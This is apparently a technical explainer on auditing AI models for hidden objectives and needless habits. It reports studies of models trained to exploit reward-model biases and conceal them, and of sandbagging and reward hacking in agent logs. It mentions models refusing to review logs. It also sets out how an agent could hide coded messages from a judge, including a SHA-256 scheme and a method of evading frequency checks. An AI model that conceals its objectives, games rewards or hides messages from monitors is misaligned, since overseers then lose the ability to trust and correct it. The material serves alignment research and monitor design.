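The documents describe an opposing authority because a model that learns only what the grader prefers may infer that users want the same thing. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required one-line lists. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and started writing one-line lists. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, since models can recognise that as a test. When they tried it, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user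 as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style.

The method was validated on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. One was trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please.

They then applied it to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% after reading that it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers compare rates by log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale,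 the gap between the two rates grew from 0.7 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's supposed preferences also tended to influence style more as training went on, though the size of the increase varied.

This is strong evidence of a learned objective, because the two late copies differed only in what they had read. The model's written reasoning often made the choice explicit, so the objective was not necessarily hidden. But reading the reasoning would have missed some cases. In a separate set of tests, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. The method doesn't reveal whether a model values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal, and each result applies only to the kind of task tested.

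A developer could adapt the test to the lighthouse habit, though nobody has tried this. One copy of the policy would read that the grader prefers lighthouses and users prefer anchors, and the other would read the reverse. If both copies use the lighthouse in 60% of answers, the habit doesn't depend on beliefs about the grader. If the first copy uses it in 85% of answers and the second in 10%, that would suggest the policy uses lighthouses because it expects the grader to reward them.

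### The audit of a planted objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of whether people could find a model's hidden objective without knowing what it was. They trained a version of Claude to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly, even when people would not want it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they taught the model that reward models have 52 biases, all of them invented. These included favouring chocolate in recipes, whether or not it suits the dish, and camelCase variable names in Python, where snake_case is more standard.

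Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents describing the biases, then used imitation and reinforcement learning to make it exploit most of them and conceal that it was doing so. The model had a reason to conceal this because, according to one of the invented biases, reward models gave extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in reward training might affect a model's behaviour.

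Many of the resulting behaviours were needless additions. The replication's model put population figures in brackets after the names of countries, recommended films, encouraged users to vote and wrote numbers with pointless decimals. When asked about its hidden goal, it denied having one and wrote that July has 31.0 days. A second critic could flag each of these additions, but it would report them as dozens of unrelated quirks. The way the behaviour spreads shows that they have a common cause.

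Marks and colleagues held back a few biases that the model had read about but was never rewarded for exploiting. The model exploited them anyway, which would not be expected if it had only learned a set of separate habits. The number held back is five in the replication, but Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who took part in the audit, recalled four on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Bricken also described an experiment with a habit that appeared in none of the training documents. Someone tells the model that Stanford researchers have discovered that AIs love giving financial advice, then asks about volcanoes, and the model starts giving financial advice.

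That experiment raises a doubt about what the objective was, because the invented discovery concerns what AIs do and doesn't mention what reward models score highly. According to Bricken, the training documents described these behaviours as ones that people hate but AI models always show, and he concluded that the model "will do whatever AI models are found to do". A model that acts out a description of itself and a model that seeks reward would both put chocolate in recipes. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues didn't include AI models acting on the preferences in their documents. To separate the two explanations, the developer could tell one copy that reward models favour financial advice but AI models avoid giving it, and tell another copy the reverse.

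In the audit, four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had samples of its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Bricken said the teams had three days and one interpretability team finished in 90 minutes.

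One successful technique had the model write the user's next message, because it had learned to conceal its objective only when writing as the assistant. Interpretability teams also looked at which internal features were active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and found one for reward-model biases.

The audit can't show which kind of access mattered, because the three successful teams had both weights and data. With only one team in the other group, skill or luck could also explain some of the difference. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later gave AI agents the same problem and found that both interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to solving it. An agent working alone solved it 13% of the time, often because it fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both figures may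 be too high, because Anthropic had used this problem while developing the agents.

### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B so that others could study it. They used the original synthetic documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. An answer's score depended on how many of the applicable invented biases it exploited.

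DPO made the model exploit both the trained biases and the five held-out ones. When the team instead fine-tuned the model to imitate high-scoring answers, the behaviour did not spread to the held-out biases. Two models can therefore show the same quirks when only one has a broader tendency behind them. Developers can try to tell a habit from an objective by testing behaviours that training never rewarded. This is easy when they planted the biases themselves, but much harder with an ordinary model, because nobody has a list of the related behaviours it might have learned.

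The replication's final stage of training taught the model to resist questioning. Before this stage, an automated questioner got confessions from the model. Afterwards it almost never did, even when it was given the secret or could write the first words of the model's reply.

The team also tried two simple methods that had worked on the original model. Having the model write the user's next message had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a description of an assistant that behaves strangely had done so in 11.4%. On the replication, 100 samples of each revealed essentially nothing. If the true rate were 1.2%, 100 samples would have about a 30% chance of revealing nothing, so the first failure could be bad luck. At 11.4%, the chance is about one in 180,000, so the second failure reflects a real difference between the models.

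Looking inside the model was more promising. The team used an existing sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the synthetic documents, and found a feature that was active when the model cited a population, added a needless decimal or recommended a film. It was also active on the documents describing the biases, which suggests that the model had linked the behaviours to those documents. But the feature also responds to chemistry terms and other technical text, and the team didn't test whether an auditor could have used it to find the objective. *Position* warns against treating active features as causal evidence. A stronger test would be to suppress the feature and check whether all the additions become rarer.

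### AuditBench

One planted objective is too small a sample for comparing auditing methods. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models, planting each of 14 behaviours in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, are rare. In one, the model hides statements about AI welfare, written as character codes, in text that appears to be meant for training data.

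The four copies differ in how they learned the behaviour and how they learned to hide it. Two learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and two from 40,000 documents reporting that earlier evaluations had observed it. In each pair, one copy learned to hide the behaviour by imitating answers that did not reveal it, while the other also learned from confessions labelled as bad examples. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before any concealment training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. Concealment training that included the confessions reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

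The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and then listed up to ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers gave it one extra tool at a time:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
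| Supplying the start of a reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. Without a helper model to write varied prompts, text completion and the other two prompting tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. The investigator never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Honesty steering did harm because the targets often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

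The best tool's success varied widely with how the target model was trained. Text completion with a helper model found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, and in 82.6% with the stricter training. Its overall average of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on conversation-trained models. Across all the tools, the easiest group of models averaged 51.3%. The hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stricter concealment training, averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat on that group by more than 2.1 points.

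This matters for a second critic because ordinary reward training resembles training on demonstrations more than training on documents that describe a behaviour. A developer who validated an audit only on document-trained models could greatly overestimate how often the audit would find habits learned in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces inside a model, so even their hardest targets may be easier to audit than models whose behaviour developed gradually.

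Some failures occurred because the investigator didn't create the situation that triggered the behaviour. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and the investigator rarely found it through ordinary chat because the investigator rarely claimed to work at Anthropic. When the target wrote users' messages itself, some of the users it invented said they worked there. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker concealment training.

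In other failures, the investigator misread good evidence. Conversation summaries directly described one model's growing enthusiasm, but the investigator took it for flattery. A developer could similarly recognise a feature that the critic flags but misjudge its cause. Better investigators should help, as Rosu and Wang's trained auditor suggests. However, the ten-guess rule makes these success rates higher than they would be in practice, because a developer would still have to work out which of the ten guesses was right.

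Access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee success either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared two such models and three harmless ones. According to an accompanying post with the same title, the auditors classified one of the five correctly using conversation and probes of the models' internal activity. They classified two correctly once they could also fine-tune the models, which is still fewer than the three they would have got right by calling every model harmless.

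### When a judge cannot tell chance from a code

These audits failed for practical reasons that better tools might overcome, but there is a deeper limit on detecting concealed messages. Arbital's *Informed oversight* argues that a judge may be unable to reward the right outputs from another agent, even if the judge is more capable than the agent, because the agent may have had thoughts while choosing an output that the judge doesn't have and can't reconstruct. For example, a judge that wants cat pictures without hidden messages has to give every cat picture the same score if it can't tell which ones contain a message.

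Arbital makes the problem precise with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. SHA-256, a common one, turns any input into 256 bits. Suppose the judge wants a random string. An honest agent generates 256 random bits. A dishonest agent picks a secret string x, puts 111 in front of it, applies SHA-256 and outputs the result. To prove that the output is not random, the judge needs to find x. Checking one candidate takes a single calculation, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidates if x has 100 bits. At a trillion a second, trying them all would take about 40 billion years.

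The dishonest string can carry a message. Suppose the agent and an accomplice share a secret 100-bit key and agree on four possible messages. The agent combines the key with the message's number and applies SHA-256 to produce the string. The accomplice computes the four possible results and sees which one matches. The judge doesn't have the key, so the string looks random to it. A more intelligent judge would have the same problem unless it found a way to reverse the function. If the judge rewards random and coded strings equally, the agent has no reason to choose the random one.

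The problem is much easier if the judge wants a string that comes from the function, because the agent can prove this by revealing x. If the judge instead wants a random string, x is a proof of wrongdoing, and only the wrongdoer has it. A comment on Arbital's page makes the general point that some good outputs have a short proof that they are good, but an output that should contain no message can only be proven bad. Similarly, a policy can justify a safety warning by identifying whom it protects, but it has no short way to prove that its choice of a lighthouse means nothing.

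Counting features doesn't solve this, because a policy can encode a message in its choices without overusing any of them. If a policy always picks the lighthouse, that choice carries no information. If it picks the lighthouse 40% of the time and each of three other images 20% of the time, exactly as people do, its relative entropy to the human distribution is zero. It then appears to have no habit, but each choice could carry up to 1.9 bits. Making a policy's choices more varied can therefore remove a repetitive habit while also allowing the choices to carry more hidden information.

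One remedy is to require the agent to make its choice in a provably random way. In the lighthouse case, the policy could list four suitable images in a fixed order, and a developer-controlled program could pick one. The policy would then not influence which of the four appears, but it would still choose the list and write the sentences around the image, and either could carry a coded message. Randomness also suits only choices where every option is equally good, which rules out choices such as a drug dose. Arbital therefore says the remedy probably does not extend far beyond problems like the random string.

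The judge could instead examine how the agent arrived at its output. In principle, this would give the judge everything the agent knew, but only if the judge understood how the agent thinks.

### Measuring a message by its effect

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in something that looks ordinary. Traditional detection compares a suspect text with a reference distribution of innocent ones. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this is circular for a language model's reasoning, because a developer must already know which samples are innocent to build the reference. Texts with a perfectly hidden message would also match the reference distribution exactly, so the comparison would miss them.

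Their alternative is to measure how much the text improves a reader's performance on a task. An auditor chooses the task and compares the gains of two models, a Receiver that may have the code and a Sentinel, which is a trusted model of similar ability without the code. If the Receiver gains I_R and the Sentinel gains I_S, the steganographic gap is I_R − I_S. Dividing by I_R gives the normalised gap, 1 − I_S/I_R, which is the share of the useful information that only the Receiver can use.

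In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to track a series of coin flips while writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Reading its own reasoning improved the model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A Sentinel that had learned only "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points from the same text, for a normalised gap of 1 − 37/52, or 0.29. The gap was 0.92 with a Sentinel that had learned none of the code words, and about zero when the same model served as both Receiver and Sentinel.

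The method finds only messages that affect the chosen task. In one test, a cipher scrambled letters but left digits alone. A Sentinel could still solve mathematics problems from the scrambled reasoning, so the gap on that task was near zero. The gap was large when the task was to notice remarks about being tested. An auditor therefore needs some idea of what a message might be about.

A code that everyone can read also produces no gap. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones. The Receiver and Sentinel both predicted the loan decision correctly from the summary 88% of the time. The tone was an unjustified feature that affected the outcome, but it wasn't secret. A critic that checks whether the application supports the tone could still flag it.

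Comparing effects doesn't remove the limit that Arbital describes, but it gives the judge more to observe. In the SHA-256 example, the judge still can't tell a coded string from a random one by looking at it, but if the accomplice performs a task much better after seeing the string, the judge has evidence of a message. The judge must be able to capture the text, show it to both readers and test their responses safely. The effect must also appear during the test, and an accomplice can hide it by waiting or deliberately doing badly.

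A positive gap also doesn't prove intent, because the Sentinel may be less capable than the Receiver or the auditor may have prompted it poorly. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several Sentinels of different abilities, since a gap that remains with the most capable ones is better evidence of a hidden code.

Nobody has applied this test to the lighthouse. A developer would start with a specific suspicion, for example that the image reveals whether the user mentioned a debt. The developer would remove any direct mention of debt from the answers, then have a copy of the policy and another capable model guess which users had mentioned one. Suppose both are right 50% of the time without the answers, but with them the copy reaches 80% and the other model 55%. The gap is 25 points, or 0.83 when normalised. The developer would then replace each image with a randomly chosen one and repeat the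 test. If the copy's accuracy falls to about 55%, the image carried most of the signal. If it stays near 80%, the signal is somewhere else in the answer.

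## Choosing how to act on a flag

A developer can act on a critic's flag in four ways. A person can read the flagged output and decide whether it has a fault. The developer can leave the output out of the next model's training data. If many flags concern the same feature, the developer can repair the reward model that scores it too highly. A program can also lower the policy's reward whenever the critic raises a flag, without a human check. Each option needs a more accurate critic than the previous one does, because a reviewer loses only a couple of minutes to a wrong flag, whereas an automatic penalty based on one changes what the policy learns.

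### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a policy writes 100,000 outputs, and 500 of them (0.5%) contain a needless feature worth acting on. If the critic catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the sound outputs, it raises 475 correct flags and 1,990 false ones. Its precision is only 19% (475/2,465) because there are 199 sound outputs for every bad one.

Precision is cπ / (cπ + f(1 − π)), where c is the share of bad outputs that the critic catches, f is its false alarm rate and π is the prevalence, the share of outputs that are bad. If half the outputs were bad, the same critic's precision would be 98%. A developer who tests a critic on equal numbers of good and bad outputs will greatly overestimate its precision in ordinary use. To reach 90% precision at a prevalence of 0.5%, this critic would have to wrongly flag no more than about one good output in 1,900.

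Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, studied this problem in judges that look for "hidden intentions", covert agendas that steer what users believe or do. They defined ten categories, including strategic vagueness, unearned authority, covert product promotion and flattery that reinforces the user's beliefs. For each category, they generated 400 prompts and had small open models answer them, with instructions that produced the behaviour in half the answers. This gave them 4,000 answers with known labels, and human annotators checked a tenth of them.

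Language models then judged the answers. Some received a description of the one category to look for, some received all ten descriptions, and some received only a general request to spot manipulation. The last column below applies the precision formula to each judge's average error rates, assuming a prevalence of 0.5%.

| Judge | Description given | False alarms | Misses | Precision at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
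| GPT-4.1 | One category | 10% | 12% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten | 29% | 9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 19% | 20% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | One category | 11% | 18% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten | 21% | 18% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 10% | 27% | 3.5% |
| o3 | One category | 10% | 22% | 3.8% |
| o3 | All ten | 13% | 33% | 2.5% |
| o3 | None | 3% | 52% | 7.4% |

A second critic that looks for habits nobody has listed has to work like the judges that were given no description. Among those judges, GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more cases. o3 has the highest precision without a description when bad outputs are rare, even though it looks like the worst judge on the balanced test set, where it missed more than half the cases. In 100,000 outputs, o3 would raise 240 correct flags and 2,985 false ones, whereas GPT-4.1 would raise 400 correct flags and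 18,905 false ones, so a reviewer with time for a few hundred flags would find more bad outputs with o3.

Some of the false alarms may have been correct, because an answer written to show no hidden intention, or only one kind, could contain another by accident. In other respects the test was easier than real use, because the manipulation was overt and each conversation had only one turn. Srivastav and colleagues also trained small classifiers, which did worse than the language models. When a behaviour appeared in a context missing from the training data, the classifiers' F1 fell below 0.15 for several categories. The classifiers also flagged harmless answers that shared vocabulary with manipulative ones. A developer who trains a critic on finance answers should therefore measure its false alarms again before using it on recipes.

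### How well AI auditors read agents' logs

Critics do better when they look for specific, well-defined misconduct. MALT, a dataset from the AI evaluation organisation METR (2025), contains 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks, including 103 natural cases of reward hacking. Natural cases of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, were hard to find, so METR instructed a model to sabotage its work and had another model remove mentions of that instruction from the first model's reasoning. The best language model judges caught 80–90% of bad runs at a false alarm rate of 5%.

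*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, October 2026) repeated these tests with METR's original prompt. It used two of the models METR had tested, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs.

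The sandbagging result may be optimistic, because METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious. A 5% false alarm rate is also high when faults are rare. In the example with 500 bad outputs, an auditor that caught every one would still raise 4,975 false alarms, so only 9% of its flags would be correct. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which is 40% precision. With a 5% false alarm rate, precision could reach 40% only if at least 3% of the logs were bad.

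Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are unsuitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. An estimate can correct for false alarms if the developer knows the error rates. The prevalence is (q − f)/(c − f), where q is the share of all outputs that the critic flags. In the original example q is 2.465%, so the formula correctly gives 0.465/93, or 0.5%. But if the developer believes the false alarm rate is 2% when it is actually 2.2%, the formula still gives 0.5%, while the true figure is closer to 0.3%. A small error in f can greatly distort the estimate when f is larger than the prevalence.

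Measuring such small rates takes many sound outputs that people have checked. MALT has 1,014 runs that reviewers confirmed as benign. If a critic flagged none of them, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, the critic in the example would raise about 300 false flags, for a precision of about 61%. MALT also has 8,229 runs that METR presumes benign, but METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, so even a perfect critic would appear to have a false alarm rate of about 6% on them.

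### Sending flags to people

Human review works when 19% of flags are correct, because a reviewer finds a bad output in about one of every five flagged outputs, compared with one in 200 overall. At two minutes each, the 2,465 flagged outputs take about 82 hours to review, while all 100,000 would take more than 3,300.

The developer can also review a random sample of the flags. If reviewers check 300 and confirm 58, the precision is about 19%, with a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points, so the critic has correctly flagged between about 370 and 590 outputs. This estimate doesn't depend on an assumed false alarm rate, but it does not measure how many bad outputs the critic missed. Only 25 of the 97,535 unflagged outputs are bad, so a reviewer would read about 3,900 of them, on average, to find one. Estimating the catch rate with planted flaws takes less reviewing, although the critic may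 catch planted flaws more easily than natural ones.

A second check can reduce the number of flags that people read. Suppose an automated removal test runs on every flagged passage and confirms 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. About 428 correct flags and 100 false ones remain, so precision rises from 19% to 81%. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the same language model does both, it may make the same mistake twice, and precision will rise much less.

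Better instructions can also reduce false alarms. NIST, the US standards agency, used language models to review records of agents solving cybersecurity puzzles. The models wrongly flagged legitimate solutions as unintended. They became much more reliable when given a write-up of the intended solution, and performed best with concrete examples of what did and didn't count as a problem. For a critic of needless features, the raters' list of what the prompt calls for can serve as the write-up. But examples can also hurt, as they did for the stronger judge in the Hodoscope experiments.

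A critic's explanation can mislead a reviewer too. METR used AI agents to investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that one of its analysis models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often "uncritically" took on the perspective of the agent whose record it was reading. Srivastav and colleagues found that one judge, Qwen QwQ-32B, frequently explained away manipulative answers as harmless in its written reasoning. A critic might likewise excuse a lighthouse that the policy justifies at length. Reviewers should therefore see the output before the critic's explanation, and their queue should include some unflagged outputs so that they don't expect a fault in everything they read.

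### Filtering training data

A filter acts on flags without a person reading each one. If the 100,000 outputs are examples for supervised fine-tuning, discarding everything the critic flags removes 475 of the 500 bad examples and 1,990 (2%) of the 99,500 sound ones. The share of bad examples falls from 0.5% to 0.03%. If the false flags are spread evenly, losing those sound examples will probably make little difference.

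But a critic's mistakes are rarely spread evenly. Suppose 2,000 of the examples answer users who asked for an analogy, and 1,500 of the 1,990 false flags fall on those answers. The filter then removes three-quarters of the examples that train the model to write analogies on request. The overall false alarm rate is still 2%, so the developer can't detect the problem from that rate alone. Before filtering, the developer should compare what share of each kind of request the filter would remove, and have people check any kind that would lose far more than average.

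Deleting only the flagged passage keeps the rest of the example. This works well when the flagged detail, such as a lighthouse, is confined to a single sentence. But if the critic wrongly flags a drug warning, deleting it would leave an answer that trains the model to omit the warning. Discarding the whole answer is safer in that case, because it removes one example of giving the warning without adding an example of omitting it.

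Filtering has an advantage over a live penalty because the data is fixed, so a policy cannot adjust the examples to get past the critic. However, Srivastav and colleagues point out that a filter still needs a specification of what to remove, and that manipulation is hard to specify because the line between it and persuasion depends on context. The removal test gives a clearer standard for needless features, provided that the filter receives each answer with its prompt.

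### Repairing the reward model

A repair combines many flags into one decision about a feature. If edits to 180 answers show that the reward model adds 0.30 for a lighthouse, a few wrong flags hardly matter. The developer can also test the repair on new answers before using it. But a bad repair does more harm than a bad filter, because it changes the score of every answer the policy writes in training.

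Fein and colleagues repair a reward model without retraining it by editing the internal activations that its final layer combines into a score. To find the direction that represents length, they average the activations for long correct answers, subtract the average for short correct answers to the same questions, and scale the result to a unit vector p. They then replace each answer's activations h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the component along p.

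Suppose a reward model scores a plain answer 1.0 and the same answer with a flourish 1.3. The plain answer measures 1 along the direction p, the flourished one measures 4, and the final layer adds 0.1 to the score for each unit along p. Removing p lowers the scores by 0.1 and 0.4, so both answers now score 0.9.

The method helped with length, uncertainty and the order of answers. In an older reward model that favoured long answers, the correlation between length and reward on a general test fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Several newer models preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the preference for length. The method reduced that fault as well. Uncertainty was a larger problem, as reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". Removing the uncertainty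 direction made this drop smaller in every model.

The repairs had little effect on general accuracy. Across five reward models, average accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length repair and did not change after the uncertainty repair. In a test closer to real use, each repaired model picked the answer it rated best out of 64 for school mathematics problems, and the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

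Attempts to fix two biases failed. The first was a preference for answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, which all five reward models showed in 24% to 63% of cases on questions they got right without a suggestion. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other harm. The second was a preference for the style of particular language models, which can arise from many sources that vary with the prompt. A policy might pick up a tic because the reward model favours the style of the model that had it first, and removing one direction would probably not fix that.

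*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the weights of the final layer instead of the activations. It prepares a separate edit for each of several features, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging, flattery and emoji, and limits the strength of each edit so that accuracy on ordinary preference data falls by no more than a fixed amount. For a new set of answers, it ranks the edits by how strongly the reward varies with each feature and by how much each edit would change the scores. This ranking needs no labels showing which answers people prefer, and a sample of 100 answers usually led to the same choice of edit as the full set.

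The version that combines several edits raised accuracy by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three tests of bias. The 18-point gain came on a test of pairs in which style conflicts with people's preference, where average accuracy rose from 33% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. Style no longer systematically misleads the edited models, but on these pairs they hardly distinguish the better answer from the worse one.

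The effect on a trained policy matters more for needless features. Liu and colleagues trained two small models against one of the reward models, before and after the edits, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the results:

| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality (1–10) | Needless verbosity | Flattery | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
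| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

For Qwen3-4B, the edits prevented about three-quarters of the increase in verbosity from training. Llama-3.2-3B became less verbose than it was before training, with the same quality as under the original reward. The drop in flattery can be consistent with the finding that agreement with users is hard to correct, because the two teams measured different things. Fein and colleagues tested whether a reward model could stop favouring wrong suggestions and still favour right ones. A policy can flatter less but also agree less often when the user is right, and the ratings in the table would not show this.

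Some repairs avoid side effects mainly by doing little. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) identified the neurons in a reward model whose activity tracks five features, such as length and exclamation marks, and fixed each neuron at its median value. They compared this with a plain length penalty on the RM-Bench benchmark. For one reward model, the penalty lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 82.4% in cases where the better answer was also the more polished one, and raised it from 49.8% to 59.6% in cases where it wasn't. The neuron method barely changed either figure, at 89.0% and 49.0%, and its overall accuracy was lower than the penalty's, 71.2% against 73.0%.

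The neuron method did better than the length penalty when Shinoda and colleagues used reward models to label training data. A Llama model trained on labels from a smaller reward model won 47.5% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo. The neuron method raised this to 50.1%, while the length penalty lowered it to 40.2%. The penalty did best when the score was corrected for length, so which method looks better depends partly on whether longer answers deserve credit. Bias tests alone are therefore not enough to choose a repair. The developer should also train a small policy with each candidate and have people rate the answers.

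All three methods start with features that someone has already named, and the critic can supply new ones. For the lighthouse, the developer could compute a direction from pairs of answers with and without it, though nobody has tested this for such a specific image. The repair would apply to every prompt, including those where the user asked for an analogy. This would do little harm if the reward model separately gives credit for following the request. The developer can check this by scoring answers where a lighthouse is needed, before and after the repair.

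### Changing the policy's reward

A developer who can't repair the reward model can use the critic's suspicion score, a number from 0 to 1, to adjust each output's reward. The simplest way is to subtract a multiple of the score. Another is a gate, which multiplies the reward by one minus the score. Adversarial Reward Auditing uses a version of the gate.

Suppose again that the plain answer scores 1.0 and the one with the flourish scores 1.3, and that the critic gives them suspicion scores of 0.1 and 0.5. Subtracting half the suspicion score from each answer's score gives 0.95 and 1.05, so the answer with the flourish still ranks higher. Multiplying each answer's score by one minus its suspicion score gives 0.90 and 0.65, so the plain answer ranks higher.

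The penalty failed because it was too small. The answer with the flourish scores 0.3 higher in reward and 0.4 higher in suspicion, so the developer has to subtract more than 0.75 times the suspicion (0.3/0.4) to rank it below the other answer. A smaller penalty may have no effect, because if GRPO compares only these two answers, its scaling gives the flourish the same advantage whether it leads by 0.3 or 0.1. The right multiple also varies by feature, because the reward model adds more for some features than for others.

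The gate has a different fault. It works only with positive rewards, and a reward model's scores can be negative because only the differences between them matter. The table shows what happens if every score is 2 points lower:

| Rule | Plain | Flourished | Plain, 2 lower | Flourished, 2 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1.00 | 1.30 | −1.00 | −0.70 |
| Subtract half the suspicion | 0.95 | 1.05 | −1.05 | −0.95 |
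| Multiply by one minus suspicion | 0.90 | 0.65 | −0.90 | −0.35 |
| Convert to 0–1, then multiply | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

When scores are negative, multiplication raises the scores of suspicious answers. The flourished answer rises from −0.70 to −0.35, and its lead grows from 0.30 to 0.55. A policy trained this way would learn to add flourishes to its worst answers. The formula in the last row prevents this by first applying σ, which puts every reward between 0 and 1, so higher suspicion always lowers the reward. The developer should apply the gate before GRPO subtracts the group average, because the subtraction makes about half the values negative and would bring the problem back.

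Both formulas work the same way whether a flag is correct or wrong. Suppose the extra passage warns about mixing a drug with alcohol, and the critic mistakenly gives it a suspicion of 0.5. If the scores are the same as in the example, the gate again produces 0.90 and 0.65, and the policy learns to leave out the warning.

Wrong flags do more damage when they follow a pattern. If the critic wrongly flags 2% of sound outputs at random, the penalties fall equally on answers with and without any given feature, so they add noise but have little effect on what the policy learns. If it wrongly flags 40% of drug warnings, the policy can avoid the penalty by dropping them, even if the overall false alarm rate is only 2%. Developers who use flags as training penalties should therefore measure false alarms separately for each kind of feature that people need, such as warnings, requested analogies and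 error handling. Including many sound examples in the critic's training, as Rosu and Wang did with benign targets, should help, but only for the kinds of feature those examples contain.

The critic can also become less precise as the policy adapts to it, so its precision measured before training is weak evidence of its precision a thousand steps later.

A gentler but untested option is to remove the bonus for a flagged passage without adding a penalty. A program deletes the passage, the reward model scores the answer again, and the policy receives the lower of the two scores. The answer with the flourish then scores 1.0, the same as the plain one. A wrongly flagged warning would also lose its bonus, but the policy would have no reason to prefer answers without the warning. This method works only for features that raise the reward, and the reward model has to score flagged answers twice.

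### Removing the cause or penalising the symptom

Repairing the reward model or filtering the data removes a cause of the habit. A penalty discourages the habit but leaves the cause in place, so the reward model still adds 0.30 for each lighthouse and the critic's penalty has to offset it.

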